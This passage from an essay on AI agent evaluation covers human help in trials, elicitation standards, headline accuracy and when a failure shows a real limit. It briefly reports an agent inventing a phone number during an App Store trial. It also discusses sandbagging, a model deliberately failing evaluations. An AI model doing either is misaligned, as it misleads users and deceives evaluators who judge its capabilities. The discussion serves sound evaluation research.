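The scale and the reporting table are illustrations made for this report, not published standards, and all the numbers in the second table are invented. The money figures cover the model and other running costs but not wages.

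With these numbers, the unfairness objection would be partly right, because the agent can do more than the first row suggests. But reminders and general feedback, which any motivated user could give, would account for only one extra success in ten. Most of the improvement would come from removing obstacles, which a fair tester should do anyway, and from an expert's help. The last row is included because an experienced seller hardly needs an agent to succeed. For that seller, the agent mainly saves time, since directing it takes an hour and a half and doing the job alone takes ten hours.

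Evaluators should decide before the trial begins how much human help to allow and who will give it. If people can step in whenever a run is going badly, the evaluators can decide afterwards how much of it to call unaided. Evaluators should also avoid penalising the agent for asking questions, because such a penalty may have encouraged the agent in the App Store trial to invent a phone number.

### What the extra rows cost

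The sixty runs with the agent would cost $9,400 and take about 71 hours of people's time, and the seller would spend another 100 hours working without the agent. A small shop could afford that, but running Carlini's compiler project sixty times, at $20,000 a run, would cost $1.2 million.

Even ten runs per level wouldn't settle much. If expert direction worked no better than removing obstacles, a gap at least as large as four successes versus eight would appear by chance about one time in six. Evaluators with little money would probably learn more from many runs at two or three levels than from a few runs at all six. For most purposes, the levels to test would be no help, help with incidental obstacles, and the help that expected users are likely to provide.

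When the task takes place in a sandbox, evaluators can use a cheaper method. They can save the state of the agent's computer at the point where it got stuck, make several copies, and give the agent a different kind of help in each. This shows directly whether a reminder would have been enough. It doesn't show what a helper could have prevented earlier, and it doesn't work when the task involves customers or Apple's reviewers, because evaluators can't return people to an earlier state.

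At the lower levels, evaluators can easily control for differences between helpers by writing the reminders in advance and sending every agent the same ones. Experts who direct an agent can't follow a script, because they have to respond to what the agent does. For expert direction, evaluators need more than one expert and should report each one's results separately, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the expert.

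If a person gives the agent more help than reminders, evaluators also can't credit a success to the agent alone. "The agent built the shop" becomes "an experienced seller and an agent built the shop, with 90 minutes of the seller's time". That result is still useful to other sellers, but it no longer shows what the agent would do on its own.

### Matching the trial to the decision

A trial meant to show how dangerous a model could be if misused should reflect what a capable, determined person could get out of it. The clearest official standard for this is in the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The Code is voluntary, and the Commission says its safety and security chapter concerns only a limited number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter covers those companies' own risk assessments and the outside evaluations they commission, but not independent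 projects such as AI Village.

Companies that sign the chapter promise elicitation that is at least state of the art. At a minimum, they have to match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in whichever risk scenario they are assessing
- the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with the same scaffold and tools as the products they plan to build on it

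Testing a model in a plain chat window doesn't meet this standard if a criminal would build a better scaffold. Evaluation teams must also have the engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. Where appropriate, they get the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never refuses a request. A production model may be the wrong choice for a misuse test because a determined person might get around its safeguards.

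The signatories have in effect accepted part of the unfairness objection, because they treat a test as defective if it leaves out what a capable user would do to get more from the model. But the Code's examples of elicitation are computing budgets, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, further training and prompts, all of which evaluators can arrange before the run. The examples do not include a person steering the agent while it works, although a capable criminal would surely do this. To match such a criminal, evaluators arguably need to run an assisted trial, with a helper as knowledgeable as the criminal in the scenario.

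The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers disclose about this. The reported measures it cites include flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and five attempts at each question about biological or similar weapons. These also give the model more resources, but not a human partner.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is more specific about how malicious users differ. It lists their skill with elicitation techniques, the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and their access to computing power. An evaluator could use these to choose the helper and the budget for an assisted trial. The institute also advises its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, correct egregious failures, and record both the techniques that worked and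 those that didn't. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

A trial for autonomous risk should use the best available scaffold and no helper. METR (2024) wrote its example protocol for this kind of risk. Testers who have too many versions of a model or scaffold to try can test a selection, but METR wants them to justify their choice. They also correct easily fixable failures during the test. METR hopes a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, though it warns that finding and correcting the failures may take a lot of labour.

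Testers can correct failures during a test without breaking the rule against helpers, because the correction stands in for a repair that somebody could have made to the scaffold beforehand. Without such corrections, they might declare an agent harmless because of a bug that next month's version won't have. Reporting the first two levels of help separately would avoid confusion by showing how the agent does with its present faults and how it might do once somebody had fixed the obvious ones.

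None of this is a settled standard for agents. METR released its protocol as a "beta" and an early working draft. NAAIMES (2026) says many of its best practices for AI testing also apply to agents, but refers readers to METR and others for questions such as how to design a scaffold.

Evaluators should test claims about products with typical users. An expert's best result would be as misleading in an advertisement as an unaided failure would be in a warning about misuse. If a company says that its agent can run a small shop, evaluators should recruit ordinary shopkeepers, give them the production model with its normal settings, let them help as much or as little as they like, and compare them with shopkeepers who don't have the agent. The Code's rule about expected use covers only part of this, because it concerns the software around the model, not the customer's skill or patience.

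### Two headlines, rewritten

"Agents cannot raise money" is the sort of headline that an unaided trial can produce. It is false as it stands, since the agents in AI Village did raise some. Their 2026 fundraiser supports something narrower:

> AI agents raised $510 for charity in a 2026 trial in which the public could not advise them.

In the article below the headline, the writer couldn't say that the agents raised less than the year before because they lacked advice, or how much an experienced fundraiser would have raised with them. A critic who wanted a harsher headline might do better to focus on the cost. Kapoor and colleagues put the Village's running costs at about $50,000 a year, so the fundraiser may well have cost more than it brought in.

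"An agent published an app by itself" has the opposite fault, because it makes the agent look more independent than it was. A fairer version would be:

> An AI agent got a simple app into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with five human interventions.

The article should also report which interventions Apple's rules made unavoidable and how long the team spent on the set-up. Kapoor and colleagues describe the result in two ways. Their paper's abstract mentions "only a single avoidable manual intervention", while the summary of their essay says that the agent made two errors, one of which required an intervention. The essay's version is better because it includes the other error, the invented phone number, which a count of interventions leaves out.

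Both rewritten headlines give the result and the amount of help, and neither is much longer than an ordinary news headline. A headline can leave out the model, the scaffold, the date and the number of attempts if the first paragraph includes them.

### When a failure counts as a limit

A tester who has seen an agent fail once can report the failure, but has to rule out several other explanations, starting with bad luck, before saying that the model can't do the task. If an agent fails n times out of n, and the runs are independent, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This upper bound is 63% after three failures and 26% after ten, and it takes about 60 failures to bring it below 5%.

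Repeating a trial can't rule out a bad set-up, since a faulty scaffold may fail the same way every time. METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, with only about ten days of access to the model. Small changes to the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't confidently say what the model was unable to do. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days would be appropriate for evaluating most risks.

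It seems reasonable to call a failure a limit of the model, at least provisionally, when all of the following hold:

- The failure recurs over several runs, and the logs show no incidental obstacle that explains it.
- It also recurs in a second scaffold of a different design.
- A larger budget no longer improves the results.
- Reminders and general feedback don't rescue the run.

The last condition comes from the unfairness objection. If a few comments from an ordinary user are enough for the agent to succeed, the tester has found a limit on the agent's ability to work alone, which may still be important but needs to be described that way. The shadow evaluations of AI research partly met these conditions. They included a second scaffold, and the main runs didn't use up their budgets, but the team ran each question only a few times and no researcher offered guidance during the runs.

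Even then, a model might be failing on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU Code requires evaluators to minimise this risk. A sandbagging model could fail in every run, in every scaffold and with any amount of feedback. Kapoor and colleagues were willing to tell their agent about the evaluation partly because a success would show the ability whether or not the agent knew, but a failure might depend on whether it knew.

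Testers can rarely rule out every explanation for a failure, so they should say which ones they assume don't apply. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. A newspaper can't require this of testers, but its reporters can ask what they tried after the first failure.

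### How long the claim lasts

A report that a model succeeded remains true of that model under those conditions, even if Apple later changes its rules and nobody can repeat the result. A claim that models can't do something may become outdated when the next model is released. Anthropic's shop, for example, became mostly profitable within months.

A finding about a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because a new scaffold might overturn it. UK AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. UK AISI describes independent evaluations as a snapshot, and thinks the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe.

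A reported limit has no fixed expiry date, so evaluators could say what would make them test again. METR (2025) does this in a sample safety framework for developers, which sets trigger points for lighter checks and for full evaluations. For a public trial, suitable triggers might be a new model from the same company, a much better scaffold, or a credible report that somebody has succeeded at the task. Until they repeat the trial, evaluators should name the model they tested and use the past tense ("Claude Opus 4.8 did not") rather than make general claims in the present tense ("agents cannot").

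Repeating the same trial is hard because agents with internet access can find more hints each year, including published accounts of earlier attempts. Releasing logs, as advised, lets critics check whether the first trial was fair, but a later agent may read them and learn where the first agent went wrong. Evaluators could publish the logs and keep a second task of similar difficulty private. They would also need to run the old model on this new task before saying how much the newer model had improved.
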